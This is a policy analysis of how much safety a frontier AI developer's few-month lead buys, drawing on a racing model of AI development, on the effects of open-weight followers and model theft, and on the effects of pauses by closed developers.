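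A six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead Amodei describes over Chinese models, but nearly as long as the average time one company stays at the top. That may be why he calls the delay "very substantial". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when the work is finished. The same blog reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had already lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June.

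The main objection to protecting a five-month lead is that it is too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, protecting the lead doesn't solve the problem, although the five months could still help while governments negotiate.

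Another objection is that the leader may never use its lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, people in Washington told Qian that the US should get further ahead of China before slowing down. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to racing for a lead at all, since it makes others race too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

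*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rival states would sabotage a project that seemed about to give one country dominance. It still favours strong weight security, mainly to keep dangerous models from terrorists, and that reason applies even if no country can safely keep a long lead.

### A model of how much safety a lead buys

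A lead can make a developer safer even if the developer cares only about its own success, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

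A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up holds back as long as

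s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore takes precautions up to Δ/e, or complete precautions if its lead is longer than e.

Up to that point, safety rises in proportion to the lead, so even a short lead adds some. If a twelve-month lead were just enough for complete safety, a four-month lead would provide a third of that safety and a seven-week lead about 13%. This contradicts the claim that a few months aren't worth protecting. But it also means that protecting a five-month lead over open-weight models does little for safety if an equally hostile closed rival is seven weeks behind.

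Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but rivals may not be equally hostile. If enmity varies, each rival sets its own limit on the leader's safety. With the same twelve-month scale, a closed rival seven weeks behind with an enmity of 0.3 holds the leader to 45% of complete safety, while an open-weight rival five months behind with an enmity of 1 holds it to 42%. An American company that would tolerate another American company's success might therefore feel more pressure from a Chinese developer much further behind than from its American rival.

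### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

The model's most surprising result is that teams take more risks when they know more. These are the chances of disaster from the paper's formulas, for full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, which makes the largest possible difference in capability worth twice as much as dropping all precautions:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
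| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race has little reason to cut corners on safety. Cutting them makes its AI more dangerous whenever it wins, but changes who wins only if the race is close. A leader that sees a rival just behind knows the race is close and cuts its precautions heavily. Seeing a comfortable lead at other times doesn't make up for this, because the leader would have cut few corners even without knowing its position and so has little safety left to gain.

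Ignorance is always safest in this model, but full knowledge isn't always the most dangerous. If enmity is low and skipping precautions makes teams much faster, they can take fewer risks when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Extra teams usually add danger, as in the table, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

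Public benchmarks move real developers towards the last row, although the capabilities of unreleased models stay partly hidden. Security that also hides those capabilities could therefore lower the risk in this model, in addition to protecting a developer's lead of some months. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and agreements between teams also reduce risk in the model. This is one argument for using outside evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do, since they might confirm a company's precautions without telling its rivals how good its next model is.

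### When followers publish their weights

Several of the model's assumptions fail if the followers publish their weights. Capabilities are no longer independent, since any team can start from the best open-weight model. The leader's advantage over every rival is then at most its advantage over that open-weight model, and teams that would have been too far behind to compete can do so again.

The race model also has only one winner, and only the winner's precautions count. Once a follower has published an AI model that is nearly as capable, anyone who runs it chooses their own precautions and can remove the developer's safeguards. A disaster can then come from the follower's model even if the leader is completely safe. The leader's margin therefore gives a period of lower risk, whereas in the race model the winner's precautions alone determine the risk.

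A follower's motives may also differ from those of the teams in the model, which cut precautions to win. A company that releases its weights openly may want customers or reputation instead, and might publish on the same date however far ahead the leader is.

Bostrom's paper addresses openness directly, but mainly in the sense of developers promptly publishing their code and ideas. If everybody has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the developers, so more of them are close to the frontier. He gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to design and test after the AI is otherwise finished. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. A seven-month lead over followers leaves just enough time for the work, but a four-month lead does not. Even seven months is enough only if no closed rival is closer and willing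 to go ahead without the safety measure.

Bostrom also considers safety measures that make the AI less efficient, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower. We can roughly convert such a loss into time if we treat it like a loss in training and assume, as before, that training becomes ten times as effective each year. A measure that halves efficiency then delays a developer by about three and a half months, which a leader who is four to seven months ahead could absorb. A tenfold loss would set the leader back a year and a hundredfold loss two years, so it couldn't accept either without falling behind.

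Unlike Bostrom's open developers, the open-weight followers of 2026 publish months after the leader has reached the same level, and they usually release a finished model without everything needed to build the next one. Both differences help the leader, so openness only shortens its lead while removing most of the followers' leads over one another.

### What a pause by closed developers would buy

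In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants the slowdown coordinated, first among democracies and then with China if possible, and considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Asking what closed developers could achieve by stopping alone is still useful because it shows how much depends on the followers.

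If closed developers pause and open-weight developers can keep improving at the same rate without anyone to follow, open-weight models reach the paused models' level in four to seven months and then pass it. However long the pause lasts, it then delays a dangerous capability by four to seven months. After a one-year pause, open-weight models would be five to eight months ahead.

Followers that depend on the leaders' advances would take longer to catch up without them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't learn from American advances. The estimate builds on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones.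 The institute calculated that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

If that is right, Chinese developers would catch up with the paused models and then make little further progress until 13 or 14 months after the pause began, when their own resources would allow it.

| Followers | Delay from a one-year pause | Delay from a two-year pause |
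|---|---|---|
| Keep their pace without leaders | 4–7 months | 4–7 months |
| Would be 13–14 months behind on their own | 12 months | 13–14 months |

The lower row is probably somewhat optimistic, because the followers could build on what they had already learned. The estimate also covers Chinese models in general, some of which are closed. But it suggests that a one-year pause might gain most of a year, while a second year would add very little without China's agreement.

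Both rows assume that every leading closed developer stops. If one continues, the delay is only that developer's lag behind the frontier, which may be a few weeks.

Slowing down gives up less of a lead than stopping does. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up some computing power loses little ground. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, using only half of the American computing power would lose a quarter of that, or a little over three months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at nine to one, which is worth about ten months on the same scale. He considers the computing advantage a better measure of the American position than its models' lead of a few months, because computing power can also run more AI researchers and more AI workers. The article says this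 advantage could weaken if China pools its computing power or if export controls fail.

Developers could also keep building models but release them later. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the American lead or even widen it, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But the delay would make weight security more important. The time before release in the margin formula would grow, so a thief who stole the weights early would be further ahead of the public.

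Theft could also undo a pause. If followers can match the frontier's pace without help, stealing the best model on the first day removes nearly all of the four to seven months. If they can't, the stolen weights help them catch up sooner but don't by themselves get them much further. Amodei's plan therefore combines slowing down with stronger protection against model theft, chip controls and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

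### The opposite conclusion from Kimi K3

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from the narrow gap. NDTV reports that after Kimi K3 launched in July, he argued that the US must not slow AI development with excessive regulation. President Trump has taken a similar line, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

Sacks has a point if followers can keep improving without the leaders and the slowdown lasts longer than the lag, because the US would then fall behind. But a shorter slowdown wouldn't necessarily lose the lead. In June, according to Axios, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, several times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. And if K3's developers got close partly by learning from American models, K3's success is weak evidence that they would overtake those models if they stopped improving.

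Amodei's proposed speed limit is a harder case. According to Freedom Bunker, he wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. One wait is shorter than even a four-month lag. Two a year would total four to six months, which would use up most of the lag if developers lost all of that time and followers didn't slow down. Developers wouldn't lose all of it, since people and older models could continue the research, but the delay would recur with every new model.

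### Time for everyone else to prepare

A thin margin can be useful even if the leading developer doesn't use it to take more care. In a 2025 essay, Toner treats the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as a buffer in which society can adapt. AISI takes the same view of open models' lag in hacking ability, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to use the time to improve their basic security and adopt AI-enhanced defences.

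This gives a stronger reason for weight security than the race does, because it holds even if the leader doesn't stay ahead. Each new capability has its own window, and a closed rival seven weeks behind the leader doesn't shorten it, provided that the rival also controls who uses its model.

The value of each month depends on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose they need three months to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit and to install the fixes. With a five-month lag, they finish two months early, and losing one of those months hardly matters. If a thief publishes the model after one month, defenders are two months short. A two-month lag would leave them short even with perfect security. A few months could therefore be plenty for updating software but far too little for replacing old equipment in hospitals or power stations.

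The window helps only if defenders use it, and it's unclear how many of the flaws that Glasswing's partners found were fixed in time. An unnamed security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see which abilities are coming, and that restricting the best American systems could leave defenders with fewer ways to do this. Weight security by itself doesn't cause that problem, because a developer can guard the weights closely and still give many defenders access to the model. If it gives access to only a few, most defenders will first encounter the capability when someone publishes a model that has it.

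### Who holds a protected lead

Some people worry more about who would hold the lead than about losing it. Bostrom finds that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, a concern he notes was among the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. In Freedom Bunker's report, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a related complaint about Amodei's proposals, saying that rules for developers who can afford large legal teams let those developers shut others out. Expensive security requirements could also shut companies out, though only those capable enough to need them.

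A protected lead might also make rivals race harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the US got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has already called the proposed slowdown an attempt to keep an American monopoly. In the racing model, that reaction would mean higher enmity, which lowers the leader's safety for any given lead. If protecting the lead doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no safer than before.

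But weak security is a poor way to share power. Spies who steal a model will probably keep it for their own government, so the theft adds one powerful owner without giving the public access. Publishing weights spreads power further, though it still favours those with the hardware to run them. Bostrom expects control over advanced AI to follow existing wealth and political power if the bottleneck is computing hardware, and to depend more on luck and small groups if it is a final new idea.

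He also doubts that having many AI systems would keep any one of them in check. Developers who all start from the same public code may build systems with the same flaw. And if attacking is much easier than defending, having more independent owners makes it more likely that one of them attacks. Someone worried most about concentrated power can therefore still want strong weight security, together with outside oversight of the companies that hold the weights.
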